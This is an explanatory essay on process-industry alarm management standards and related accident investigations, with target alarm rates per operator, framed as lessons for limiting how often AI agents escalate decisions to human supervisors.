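# Alarm management standards in the process industries, and what they suggest about limiting how often AI agents escalate to humans

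## Control rooms, alarms and the standards that govern them

Alarm management is the work of deciding which conditions in an industrial plant should set off an alarm, how urgent each alarm is, and how many alarms one person can handle. It developed in the process industries, which make or move fluids and bulk materials and include oil refining, chemicals, pipelines and power generation. The two main documents in the field are EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a London-based body whose members run such plants, and ANSI/ISA-18.2, an American standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the international version of the ISA standard.

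People who supervise AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own, now face a related problem. An agent sometimes escalates, meaning it stops to ask a person for a decision, and someone supervising many agents can receive more escalations than they can read carefully. Control room operators faced a similar overload decades earlier, and engineers wrote procedures and numerical guidelines to address it.

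### The operator and the alarm

Operators sit at consoles of screens, each in charge of one section of a plant. *Terms and definitions*, from the OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange between control systems, defines an operator as a "person who monitors and makes changes to the process". Most of the minute-to-minute control is automatic. Sensors measure levels, pressures, temperatures and flows, and a computer compares each reading with its target and moves a valve to correct it. The operator changes the targets, starts and stops equipment, and steps in when automatic control cannot hold the process where it should be. Many plants also have a separate safety system that shuts equipment down without human action. Alarms are mostly for the period before such a shutdown, when automatic control is starting to fail and a person still has time to act.

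Suppose a tank fills by one percent of its height each minute and overflows at 100 percent. An engineer enters a high-level alarm setting, or setpoint, of 90 percent. When the measured level passes 90, the software marks the alarm as active, sounds a horn and flashes a line on the operator's screen. The operator acknowledges the alarm with a keystroke, which silences the horn and records that someone has seen it, then works out why the level is high and tells the inlet valve to close. If the valve takes two minutes to shut and the tank keeps filling until it does, the operator has to give that command within eight minutes of the horn, because the tank would overflow after ten. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) calls these eight minutes the allowable response time and splits the operator's work into detecting, diagnosing and responding.

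The engineer adds a deadband of, say, two percent, so that an alarm triggered at 90 clears only when the level drops to 88. Liquid in a tank ripples, and without the deadband, a level hovering around 90 would sound the horn repeatedly.

Before computers took over, that same alarm needed its own switch, wiring and lamp in a panel on the control room wall. ISA still maintains a standard for these panels, which engineers call annunciators; according to ISA's *Annunciator Sequences and Specifications* (2024), the committee work behind it began in 1955. Adding an alarm took effort and money, so engineers needed a good reason to do it. Slaugenhaupt, writing in ISA's magazine *InTech*, calls the selection of alarms in those days "largely self-regulating". On a computerised system, an engineer adds an alarm by typing a number. A single measurement can carry four alarms (high-high, high, low and low-low),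 so a plant with 2,000 measurements has room for 8,000, whether or not an operator needs them. Slaugenhaupt notes that suppliers add more through the diagnostic functions in modern instruments. A pressure transmitter, for example, can report a fault in its own electronics, and a plant may have thousands of these devices.

*Synopsis* (1997), the BP engineer Campbell Brown's notes on a colloquium about alarm floods, gives figures for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with around 11,000 alarms. Operators received about 730 alarms a day that were meant to get their attention and a further 5,970 that were only informative. In March 1997, half of the first kind came from just 70 points in the plant. When engineers tried to reduce the numbers, operators resisted because they had grown used to the activity.

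### What counts as an alarm

ISA and the IEC share one definition of an alarm, and *Alarm Management*, a page by the safety consultancy exida, explains each phrase of it. There must be a sound or a visible sign, so a limit that only writes to a log is not an alarm. The signal must be for the operator, not a maintenance technician or a manager. It must indicate something abnormal, so a pump that stopped when it was supposed to does not qualify. The condition must also be one "requiring a timely response".

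Under ISA's definition, a signal is not an alarm if the operator can do nothing about it or can wait until next week to act, however serious the problem. EEMUA's *Alarm*, an entry in its online glossary, is looser because it mentions only the malfunction or abnormal condition, not the response. A signal that a spare pump has failed is an alarm under the glossary's wording, but under ISA's only if someone has to act on it soon. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, agrees with ISA on this point. Its principles of alarm management include that every alarm should have a defined response and that its setting should leave the operator enough time to carry the response out.

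Control systems also send operators many messages that aren't alarms, and exida's *When is an "alarm" not an alarm* attributes part of the overload to plants that put all of these messages on the alarm list. Most of them can be sorted by whether something is wrong and whether someone has to respond soon.

An alert concerns something abnormal that needs assessment or action but does not qualify as an alarm. EEMUA's *Alert* describes the action as one to take "when time allows". A prompt appears when nothing is wrong but the process is waiting for a person, perhaps to enter a laboratory result or add an ingredient to a batch by hand. OPC Foundation's *Annex C Mapping to EEMUA (Informative)* reproduces EEMUA's definition of a prompt as a request for an action that the system cannot perform or that needs the operator's authority. ISA has a further category, the notice, for messages that need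 no timely response. An event is anything the system records, such as a valve opening. Many events go into a database for later study and never reach the operator.

The vocabulary is not fully settled. Some industries call an alert a "prompt", according to the same OPC Foundation annex. ISA's 2016 revision of its standard defined the alert but, as exida notes, gave no guidance on handling one. ISA later provided that guidance in a separate technical report, *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023), which also covers messages to people other than operators.

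When an AI agent asks permission to delete a set of files, its request is much closer to a prompt than to an alarm, because nothing has failed and the agent is waiting for a person to authorize the work. The target rates in the alarm standards don't include prompts, which is a reason for care in applying them to agents' requests.

### Floods, nuisance alarms and standing alarms

EEMUA's *Alarm Flood/Alarm Overload* defines an alarm flood as more alarms arriving than a single operator can physically address. To count floods, engineers commonly use a rule of thumb in which a flood begins when more than ten alarms reach one operator in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

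Alarm floods happen because equipment is connected. Slaugenhaupt gives the example of a compressor that supplies air to valves all over a process unit. When the compressor's motor fails, it sets off its own alarm, which is the useful one. Every device that depends on the air then sets off a low-pressure alarm, followed by alarms from the systems that depend on those devices, so the operator gets dozens of alarms for one problem. In an extreme case, Campbell Brown recorded floods of up to 500 alarms a minute at a blast furnace.

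A nuisance alarm sounds needlessly or repeatedly, or calls for no action. A level that fluctuates around its setpoint produces one if nobody has set a deadband. Equipment out of service for repair is another frequent source, since its sensors keep reporting readings that look abnormal but mean nothing. The harm goes beyond the interruption. A researcher then surveying British plants for the HSE told the 1997 colloquium that operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly".

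EEMUA's *Standing* defines an alarm as standing for as long as its condition persists, even if that is only thirty seconds. The standing alarms that matter to alarm management stay active for days or weeks, until they give the operator no new information and only lengthen the alarm list. The IEC calls these stale alarms.

### The documents and their current editions

The organisers of the 1997 colloquium turned away more than 30 people because it was full. It took place three years after the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and alongside the HSE's survey, which EEMUA was helping to run. In 1999 EEMUA published the first edition of its guide, written by plant users with input from the HSE. In 2003 NAMUR, a German-based association of process-control users, issued a worksheet, and ISA began work on a standard that took six years to finish.

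After that the committees borrowed from one another. The IEC adapted ISA's 2009 standard into the first edition of IEC 62682, which appeared in late 2014 under the leadership of ISA's own committee chairs. ISA then based its 2016 edition on the IEC text, and the IEC drew on that edition for its second, in December 2022. The documents agree on a great deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because much of it comes from this borrowing.

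EEMUA later revised its guide in 2007, 2013 and November 2024. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported that, for the fourth and latest edition, EEMUA restructured the guide, aligned its terms with the standards and added material on remote sites. The contents list of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) shows a new emphasis on unoccupied control rooms, along with a table that matches EEMUA's project stages to the IEC's.

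The latest changes to the standards are modest. In 2016 ISA strengthened its requirements for what control systems must be able to do and added requirements for packaged systems, which are units such as compressors that come with their own controls and alarms. The IEC's 2022 edition mostly adopts those changes.

ISA still lists the 2016 edition as its standard, though newer technical reports accompany it, and its committee was starting on a third edition in December 2022. One likely change is the addition of targets for judging a single alarm flood by its duration, number of alarms and peak alarm rate. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents but cannot issue fines, asked ISA to add these targets in June 2024, after investigating a 2022 refinery fire that killed two workers in Ohio. ISA replied that it intended to do so and provided a timetable. The CSB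 accepted the plan in May 2025 but kept the recommendation open, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

### What authority they have

EEMUA 191 is guidance, and a company can follow as much of it as it likes. The ISA and IEC standards are stricter in form. They use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a plant that claims to conform must meet every "shall". But neither ISA nor the IEC can oblige a plant to claim conformance, and the IEC states in its foreword that its publications "have the form of recommendations". The standards gain force when a regulator adopts them.

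In Britain, the HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, written for its inspectors, names the British adoption of IEC 62682 as "relevant good practice", roughly the level a hazardous site must reach or match by other means. It lists EEMUA 191 only as a related document. But the HSE's general page on alarm management refers readers to EEMUA 191 and does not mention the IEC standard, so in practice a British site needs to know both.

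The American counterpart is "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practice", a phrase from the process safety rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to Slaugenhaupt, ISA-18.2 has that standing because it is a standard rather than a guideline, and OSHA and the CSB use it as a yardstick when they evaluate systems or investigate accidents. Plants can also adopt guidelines from other countries. CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports that after the Ohio fire, the refinery's owner rewrote its alarm rules to include part of EEMUA 191, a British guide.

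For pipelines, the law itself requires alarm management. eCFR's *Control room management*, the federal rule for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids, requires each company to keep a written alarm management plan. (The rule calls the company the "operator" and the person at the console the "controller".) Every month the company must look for safety-related points that have given false alarms or had their alarms inhibited. At least once a year it must check the content and volume of everything it directs at each controller, to make sure controllers have "sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms". The rule sets no maximum alarm rate, so each company has to work out how much is too much, counting the controller's whole workload and not just alarms.

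### The lifecycle

ISA's main contribution in 2009 was to organize alarm management as a cycle of ten stages, which the IEC then adopted. According to Slaugenhaupt, plants had previously started with too many alarms and removed them one at a time. ISA wanted plants to choose alarms more carefully before putting them on a screen, and to keep checking them afterwards.

| Stage | What people do |
|---|---|
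| 1. Philosophy | Write the site's rules for what counts as an alarm and how to rank, show, change and measure alarms |
| 2. Identification | Collect candidate alarms, for example from hazard studies |
| 3. Rationalization | Decide whether each alarm should exist; record its cause, consequence, response and setting |
| 4. Detailed design | Set deadbands and delays, design the displays, write any logic that suppresses alarms |
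| 5. Implementation | Install and test the alarms; train the operators |
| 6. Operation | Respond to alarms; shelve (silence for a time, on the record) those that misbehave |
| 7. Maintenance | Test alarms periodically; repair faulty equipment |
| 8. Monitoring and assessment | Measure alarm rates, floods and standing alarms against targets |
| 9. Management of change | Review and document additions, alterations and removals |
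| 10. Audit | Compare what the site does with what its philosophy requires |

Few plants go through the stages in that order. ANSI, the body that approves American national standards, explains that starting with the philosophy suits a new plant. A plant that already has thousands of alarms can begin at stage 8, by measuring the alarms its operators receive, or at stage 10, by comparing how it manages alarms with documented good practice. It can then write its philosophy from what it finds.

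## Accidents in which alarms failed the operators

Much of this guidance followed accidents in which operators had plenty of alarms but could not use them. An early case was Three Mile Island, the nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and a presidential commission found that the station had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. CSB's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), a report on a much later accident, identifies this finding as the main stimulus for work on alarm design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidance on alarms in nuclear stations in 1981. EEMUA's guide followed in 1999, after the Milford Haven explosion exposed the same problem at a refinery.

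### Milford Haven, 1994

A severe electrical storm passed over Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven on the morning of 24 July 1994. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, where refining begins, and staff shut the unit down. During the morning they also shut down the units that depended on it, except the fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises what happened next.

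The storm had also disturbed the cracker, and a control valve had stuck shut on the outlet of its debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. The control system showed the valve as open, so liquid kept flowing into a column that could not drain. Once the column was full, the liquid left by the only remaining route, the pressure relief system, which leads to the flare.

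A flare burns off gas that a refinery must get rid of quickly. The gas first passes through a knockout drum, a vessel where any liquid drops to the bottom so that pumps can remove it. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, explains that the pumps at Milford Haven could not keep up because the refinery had replaced the drum's original pumping system years before the accident. The original system automatically pumped liquid to waste tanks at a high rate. The new one returned the liquid to the process, which wasted less of it but was slower. According to the HSE, nobody had assessed the possible consequences of the change.

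The drum overfilled about five hours after the upset began. Liquid ran into the outlet pipe, which was designed only for gas and had been weakened by corrosion, and the pipe broke at a bend. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached an ignition source 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people. Nobody died, which Marsh attributes to how few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon. The explosion also damaged buildings in a town three kilometres away, and the refinery took 18 weeks to return to full capacity.

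An alarm for high liquid level in the flare drum went off at 12:56, about 25 minutes before the explosion. In its full 1997 investigation report, the HSE recorded no evidence that anyone had seen the alarm.

The alarm figures in that report help explain the oversight. Engineers had configured about 2,040 alarms and ranked 87 percent of them as high priority, where current guidance suggests about 5 percent. With so many alarms ranked high priority, the ranking did little to help operators pick out the one for the flare drum. During the upset, a new alarm arrived every two to three seconds. On a list with room for, say, 20 alarms, each one would have scrolled out of sight within a minute.

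In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms. If an operator needed only ten seconds to read each alarm and decide what to do, the alarms would have taken 46 minutes of work, or 23 minutes for each operator. Even if the two shared the alarms equally, each received them at about 13 times the rate at which engineers now say an alarm flood begins.

The true number of alarms was probably higher than 275. Investigators took that figure from the only surviving alarm journal, the running record that a control system keeps, so it leaves out any alarms recorded elsewhere.

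In Recommendation 6 of its report, the HSE asked plants to make safety-critical alarms, including those for flare systems, distinguishable from other alarms, and to have no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor. It added that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. The HSE was allowing for operators missing even a well-designed alarm, in which case some other protection has to work.

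It also found problems besides the alarms. The operators' displays gave no overview of the process. A screen comparing liquid flow into and out of the debutaniser could have revealed that the column was filling, whatever the valve's indicator showed. Poor maintenance had left the faulty valve in service, and staff tried to keep the cracker running when they should have shut it down. Marsh describes the break in the corroded pipe as the basic cause, while the HSE blames a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. On either account, the alarm at 12:56 gave the operators a chance to stop an accident already under way, but the flood of other alarms made them much less likely to stop it.

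### Too many alarms: Toledo and Longford

The refinery fire in Ohio that led the CSB to ask ISA for new alarm flood targets had much in common with Milford Haven. In both, a morning upset lasted for hours, the refinery kept a troubled unit running, and liquid ended up in a vessel meant for gas. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) gives more detail about the alarms than the HSE could, because the control system's records survived.

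On the morning of 20 September 2022, piping leaked at a unit that treats naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid, and staff shut the unit down. The refinery kept distilling crude oil, which produced more naphtha that now had to go elsewhere. By late afternoon, a drum that collected naphtha from the top of the crude oil tower was overfilling. At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to send some of the naphtha to the refinery's coker gas plant.

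A tower in the coker gas plant was handling only vapour. It filled with naphtha and overflowed through a bypass pipe into the fuel gas mix drum, which normally holds gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. An operator in the control room radioed workers outside to drain the drum as fast as they could. Two of them, brothers, opened it and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46 p.m. and both men died.

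Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console for this part of the refinery received 3,712 alarms, or about one every 12 seconds. The refinery normally staffed that console with one operator. From 7 a.m. until the fire, only two ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms. After the night shift arrived at about 4:50 p.m., the count never fell below 24 in ten minutes, and it peaked at 281.

During the alarm flood, an operator shelved the two high-level alarms on the coker gas plant's tower as it filled. The most frequent alarm in the last hour and a quarter was for high flow from the coker gas plant to the fuel gas mix drum. The pipe between them normally carried gas, so the alarm was a clue to where the liquid was coming from. At 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve that an operator had opened at 5:41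 stayed open until 7:04, after the fire.

The mix drum's high-level alarm went off at 6:10 p.m., marked as high priority and coloured accordingly. Over the next seven minutes, 55 alarms reached the console. An operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17, just after a second alarm went off for an even higher level. One operator later recalled feeling "very overwhelmed" as the alarms kept coming.

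Much of the flood was repetition. Six measurement points produced nearly half of the 765 alarms between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. A deadband would have prevented some of these repeats, as would a delay of a few seconds before the control system sounds or clears an alarm. The refinery used several methods for controlling alarms, including shelving, but the CSB concluded that fuller use of these two simple methods would have made the flood more manageable.

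The CSB says only that operators with fewer alarms "might have identified" the source of the naphtha and stopped it. This seems fair, since the relevant alarm was sounding repeatedly and the fire started more than an hour after they opened the valve. But an operator who identified the source would still have needed to close the valve and drain the drum safely, and the refinery had no written instructions for dealing with a high liquid level in the drum.

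The CSB listed alarm flooding as one of five contributing causes. The refinery also relied on people to prevent overflows that automatic equipment could have stopped, and nobody used their authority to halt the work. In 2019, naphtha had reached the same drum through the same bypass pipe. Workers drained it safely that time, but the refinery's investigation led only to measures against a blockage in other equipment.

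The refinery's alarm figures met ISA's recommended targets in most months of 2022. Those targets use at least 30 days of data and allow flooding for about 1 percent of the time. In January, the console averaged fewer than five alarms an hour and spent 0.18 percent of its ten-minute periods in flood. It averaged about nine alarms an hour on the day before the fire and 254 an hour on the day of the fire. The CSB pointed out that 1 percent of a month is 7.2 hours, all of which can fall on one person's shift. According to a later CSB summary, the refinery now measures floods daily as well as monthly and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

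There is much less evidence about alarms for Longford, a gas plant run by Esso in Victoria, Australia. On 25 September 1998, pumps that circulated warm oil stopped, and part of the plant became so cold that its steel turned brittle. A vessel cracked when workers restarted the flow. Explosions and a fire killed two employees and injured eight others. Gas supplies stopped for 9 to 19 days, according to Kenney, Boult and Pitblado's *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* reports that about 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses were affected.

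Writers on alarm management often cite Longford. Lloyd's Market Association (2025), a trade body for London insurers, lists a "poor alarm management culture" among the problems that Esso had overlooked. The engineering company Worley says alarm flooding contributed to the severity of the failure, and recalls that alarms in the old control room came every few minutes. That rate adds up to several hundred alarms a day, but it is well below the usual threshold for a flood. It suggests that operators were used to working with alarms in the background, though it doesn't show how many they faced on the day of the accident.

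The Royal Commission that investigated Longford instead concluded that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to equip its employees with the knowledge to deal with what happened. It found that supervisors and senior managers did not understand the dangers of a pump shutdown either. A clearer set of alarms might have alerted people to the pump failure sooner, but it would not have taught them that warm oil could break cold steel unless someone had included that in the written response to the alarm.

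### Alarms that staff explained away: the Enbridge pipeline

In 2010, the staff running an Enbridge oil pipeline noticed the alarm that mattered, discussed it by phone and reached the wrong conclusion. Enbridge controlled the pipeline, Line 6B, which crosses Michigan, from Edmonton, Canada. This account follows *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

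At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown, a pipeline split open in a wetland near the town of Marshall. Three alarms appeared on the operator's screen almost at once, and at least eight more followed in the next five minutes, just enough to meet the usual definition of an alarm flood. He was also responsible for three other pipelines. He had 29 years of experience but was requalifying after six months of medical leave, with an equally experienced mentor beside him.

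One of the alarms came from software that compares the amount of oil entering a pipeline with the amount leaving it. A large difference can mean a leak. The operator told his shift lead, who contacted the analyst responsible for the software. Within a few minutes the analyst decided the cause was column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms in a pipe that isn't completely full of liquid. This can distort the software's comparison without any oil escaping.

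The alarm then cleared because the shutdown had stopped the flow. This type of alarm normally clears when flow stops, whether or not the pipe is intact. But the operator and his mentor told investigators that once it cleared, they were no longer concerned about the low pressure at Marshall.

A new shift took over that evening. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information when shifts changed, but not to write it down. The incoming shift lead and operator said nobody had told them about the alarms. At 4:04 a.m. the new operator restarted the pipeline, and eight minutes later the leak alarm returned. A second analyst also blamed column separation. He then realised he hadn't set up the software to account for a pumping station that was closed that night, which gave him one more reason to distrust its results.

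Staff pumped oil for about an hour, stopped, and tried again at 7:20 a.m. for another half hour. The pressure did not rise, and more leak alarms sounded. These two attempts put about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81 percent of the total spill. Residents had been calling emergency services about a smell of gas or oil since 9:25 the previous evening. A supervisor had just given permission for a third restart when, at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, a worker from a local gas company telephoned the control centre to report oil on the ground. Staff began to close the valves within five minutes.

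Column separation was a familiar explanation. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that Line 6B had experienced it three times in the previous 12 months, most recently about a month before the rupture. The article quotes Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert who was not part of the investigation, as estimating that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. If that is roughly right, a person who dismisses every leak alarm will be correct 99 percent of the time but miss every leak. The figure is one expert's estimate, not a count from Enbridge's records, but it fits well with the staff's readiness to believe in column separation.

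They had evidence against this explanation. Vapour pockets usually form where a pipeline changes height, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. If the pipe had merely been short of oil, pumping in hundreds of thousands of gallons should have raised the pressure.

Enbridge had made the same mistake in March 1991, when a pipeline ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Its staff in Edmonton attributed the alarms to column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The rupture led to a ten-minute limit on running a pipeline when staff could not explain its readings, according to the NTSB account quoted in The Tyee (2012). Staff far exceeded that limit in both restarts in 2010. The National Energy Board, then Canada's pipeline regulator, also found that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted alarms and had not followed approved procedures.

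A rule such as the ten-minute limit makes people treat an alarm as real when they can neither confirm it nor rule it out. This is valuable when most alarms are false, because experience then teaches people to dismiss them. But the rule will also be hard to enforce if 99 of every 100 shutdowns it requires are for false alarms. Enbridge needed both people who followed its procedure and a more credible leak alarm.

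### Alarms that never sounded: Texas City and Buncefield

In two accidents in 2005, a tank or tower overflowed while the most important alarms did not sound. On 23 March, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a tower that separates the components of petrol. They pumped liquid into it for hours while its outlet stayed closed.

According to the CSB's investigation, one high-level alarm sounded early in the startup. Crews regularly filled the tower beyond that point during startup, so they expected the alarm. A second, independent alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound. The tower's level gauge could measure only the bottom few feet, and its reading was wrong. Shortly before the explosion, it showed less than ten feet of liquid and a falling level, when the true depth was more than 150 feet.

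The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented to the open air, and the high-level alarm on that drum also failed. The explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. In its Toledo report, the CSB compared the overflows at the two BP refineries. In the 2019 incident at Toledo, one instrument showed a drum's level at 100 percent while another on the same drum was stuck at about 65 percent. The refinery had noted the discrepancy but recommended no action.

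The second accident was at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, early on 11 December 2005. A pipeline was filling a tank with petrol when the tank's gauge stuck, so the control room screen showed a constant level while the real level kept rising. The control system's high-level alarms didn't go off because they used the reading from that gauge, which never reached the level that would trigger them.

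The depot had a separate switch that should have sounded an alarm and closed off the supply when the petrol reached the top of the tank. British investigators found that the switch worked only with a padlock holding its test lever in position. Nobody had fitted one, because the supplier had not made the padlock's purpose clear to the people who installed and maintained the switch. Petrol overflowed and formed a large cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded, injuring more than 40 people and destroying much of the depot, though nobody died.

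The gauge at Buncefield had already stuck 14 times in little more than three months, so staff had reason to doubt it. But on any one night, a stuck gauge on a full tank looks the same as a working gauge on a tank that nobody is filling. Measuring the alarm rate doesn't reveal this kind of failure. The rate looks slightly better because a tank whose alarms cannot sound adds nothing to the count.

Both sites needed better maintenance and a safeguard that did not depend on an operator. Testing the alarms, as the maintenance stage of the lifecycle requires, could have revealed which ones had failed. A shut-off with its own working sensor could have stopped the flow even if every alarm had failed. Buncefield had bought a shut-off of this kind, but it did not work.

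### An alarm system switched off: Pryor Trust

Drillers on a Patterson-UTI rig in Oklahoma turned off all of their alarms the evening before a blowout. On 22 January 2018, gas burst from the gas well they were drilling, Pryor Trust 1H-9, and ignited, killing five workers.

While a crew drills a well, the hole is full of a dense fluid called mud, whose weight keeps gas in the surrounding rock. If the mud does not press hard enough, gas enters the well and pushes mud out at the top, so an early sign of trouble is that more mud comes back than the crew has put in. Someone on the rig has to notice this and close the blowout preventer, a set of devices at the top of the well that can seal it. The driller, whose role is much like that of a control room operator, had alarms for the flow of mud and for gains and losses in its volume.

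Data that the CSB obtained from the alarm system's supplier indicate that the driller switched the system off at 6:30 p.m. on 21 January, disabling both the horn and the visual signals. Apart from 20 seconds the next morning, it stayed off for the 14 hours before the blowout. The supplier had never compiled such a record before and warned that its reconstruction might contain errors.

The CSB could not establish why the drillers did this, but it offered a plausible explanation. The alarm settings suited drilling, while the crew was doing other work, including pulling the pipe out of the well. That job used a small separate tank of mud, so alarms about the main mud tanks were irrelevant. Patterson had given its drillers no guidance on which settings to use for which job.

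Leaving the alarms on would probably not have prevented the accident. The CSB worked out which alarms would have sounded during those 14 hours and found that most had nothing to do with the gas entering the well. It concluded that the system "would not have been effective" in alerting the driller. The rig's alarm was set for a gain of 15 barrels of mud or a loss of 40, whereas Patterson's policy required an alarm for a gain or loss of five barrels, or ten at most. Following the policy would not have been enough either, because an alarm at the required setting would also have sounded needlessly during much of the work.

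The CSB recommended using different sets of alarms for different kinds of work, which is called state-based alarming. On this rig, that could have been as simple as disabling the alarms for the main mud tanks whenever the crew was not using those tanks. The drillers would then have had fewer alarms and more reason to leave the rest on. The remaining alarms would still have needed settings that could detect an influx of gas during that job.

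Patterson had no alarm philosophy and had not rationalized its alarms, which seems to have been normal in drilling. The CSB quotes a 2017 conference paper that found no drilling contractor in its study that had done either. The paper also reported between 6,000 and more than 50,000 alarms in seven days on modern offshore rigs, an average of about 6 to 50 every ten minutes. A drilling industry group had objected that the existing alarm standards are better suited to plants that run steadily than to rigs, where the work keeps changing.

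Other safeguards failed at Pryor Trust too. The crew did not stop to check whether the well was flowing, although company policy required it, and fire had burned the blowout preventer's hydraulic hoses, so it did not close. Patterson told reporters that it disagreed with some of the CSB's findings (Claims Journal, 2019).

### Where fewer alarms would have helped

Fewer alarms would probably have helped most at Milford Haven and Toledo. In both control rooms, a correct and relevant alarm sounded while there was still time to act, but operators had dozens or hundreds of others to deal with. The evidence is stronger for Toledo because the records show what the other alarms were and how many were repeats.

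At Texas City and Buncefield, critical alarms failed to sound, and removing other alarms would not have changed that. Removing alarms would not have helped in the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 either, when a drilling crew in the Gulf of Mexico missed signs of gas in the data on their screens. The national commission that investigated the disaster recommended more automated alarms.

Enbridge and Pryor Trust fall in between. At Enbridge, a shorter list of alarms would have changed little on the night of the pipeline rupture, because staff had already picked out the right one. They might have taken it more seriously if there had been fewer false leak alarms in the preceding months. The Pryor Trust drillers in Oklahoma needed irrelevant alarms removed and others added to warn them of gas during the work they were doing.

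These cases cannot establish how many alarms are too many. Investigators study the alarm floods that come before disasters and seldom hear of those that end safely, so accident reports make floods look more dangerous than they usually are. At Toledo, for example, 13 percent of the console's ten-minute periods had more than ten alarms in July 2022, when the refinery was restarting after a long outage, but there was no fatal fire that month. The fire came in September, when a drum was filling with naphtha and the refinery was relying on someone at that console to notice.

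## Setting target alarm rates and measuring against them

Engineers judge whether an operator has too many alarms by counting them and comparing the count with a target. ISA, the IEC and EEMUA all publish targets. VanCamp (2016) writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the committees based these targets largely on their member companies' practical experience, and that more research into human performance is needed to confirm them. VanCamp managed alarm products at Emerson, a maker of control systems, and was a voting member of ISA's alarm committee.

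### The published targets

The central figure is an average of one new alarm every ten minutes for each operator. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), explains that operators need about ten minutes to assess a situation, correct it and see the reading recover before they are ready for another alarm. Two alarms in ten minutes is roughly the most they can manage over a long period.

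The table combines the IChemE guidance, VanCamp's list of targets, and Hills's summary of the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191, from a dissertation on alarms in the oil and gas industry. For the averages, the lower figure is the acceptable rate and the higher is the maximum manageable rate.

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1, at most about 2 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682, EEMUA 191 |
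| Average alarms in an hour | About 6, at most about 12 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Average alarms in a day | About 144, at most about 288 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 acceptable, 20 manageable | EEMUA 191 |
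| Alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset | No more than 10 | EEMUA 191 |
| Standing alarms active for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 on any day | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Standing alarms active for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 10 | EEMUA 191 |
| Shelved alarms | Fewer than 30 | EEMUA 191 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Under 1% to about 5% | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |

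The three averages are the same rate in different units, since an hour has six ten-minute periods and a day has 144. Dunn and Sands, in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, add that more than 30 alarms an hour is very likely to be too demanding. The two chair ISA's alarm committee, and they acknowledge that not everyone agrees with the numbers and that a suitable rate depends on the process and on how complicated the operator's responses are. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that EEMUA's first edition, in 1999, described five alarms in ten minutes, which is also 30 an hour, as likely to be excessive.

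The documents differ more about the worst periods. ISA and the IEC want no ten-minute period to contain more than ten alarms, while EEMUA considers up to 20 manageable. Ten alarms in ten minutes leave an operator a minute for each. According to *Facts at your Fingertips*, a reference page in the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, operators may be able to keep up with that pace briefly, but only if the alarms are simple.

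The target of at most 5 percent of alarms coming from the ten most frequent is strict. At one alarm every ten minutes, an operator receives 4,320 alarms in a 30-day month. Five percent of that is 216, so each of the ten could sound only about 22 times on average, or less than once a day. VanCamp writes that in many control systems, ten sources out of thousands account for about 80 percent of the alarms. The percentage can also rise while a plant is improving, because if engineers halve the total by removing alarms outside the top ten, the top ten's share doubles. The percentage is most useful for finding the few alarms to repair first.

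Many sites add their own action limits, which are levels at which someone must investigate. VanCamp's examples include 18 alarms an hour and 5 percent of the time in alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre designed its grading for large plants with a central control room and advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust it.

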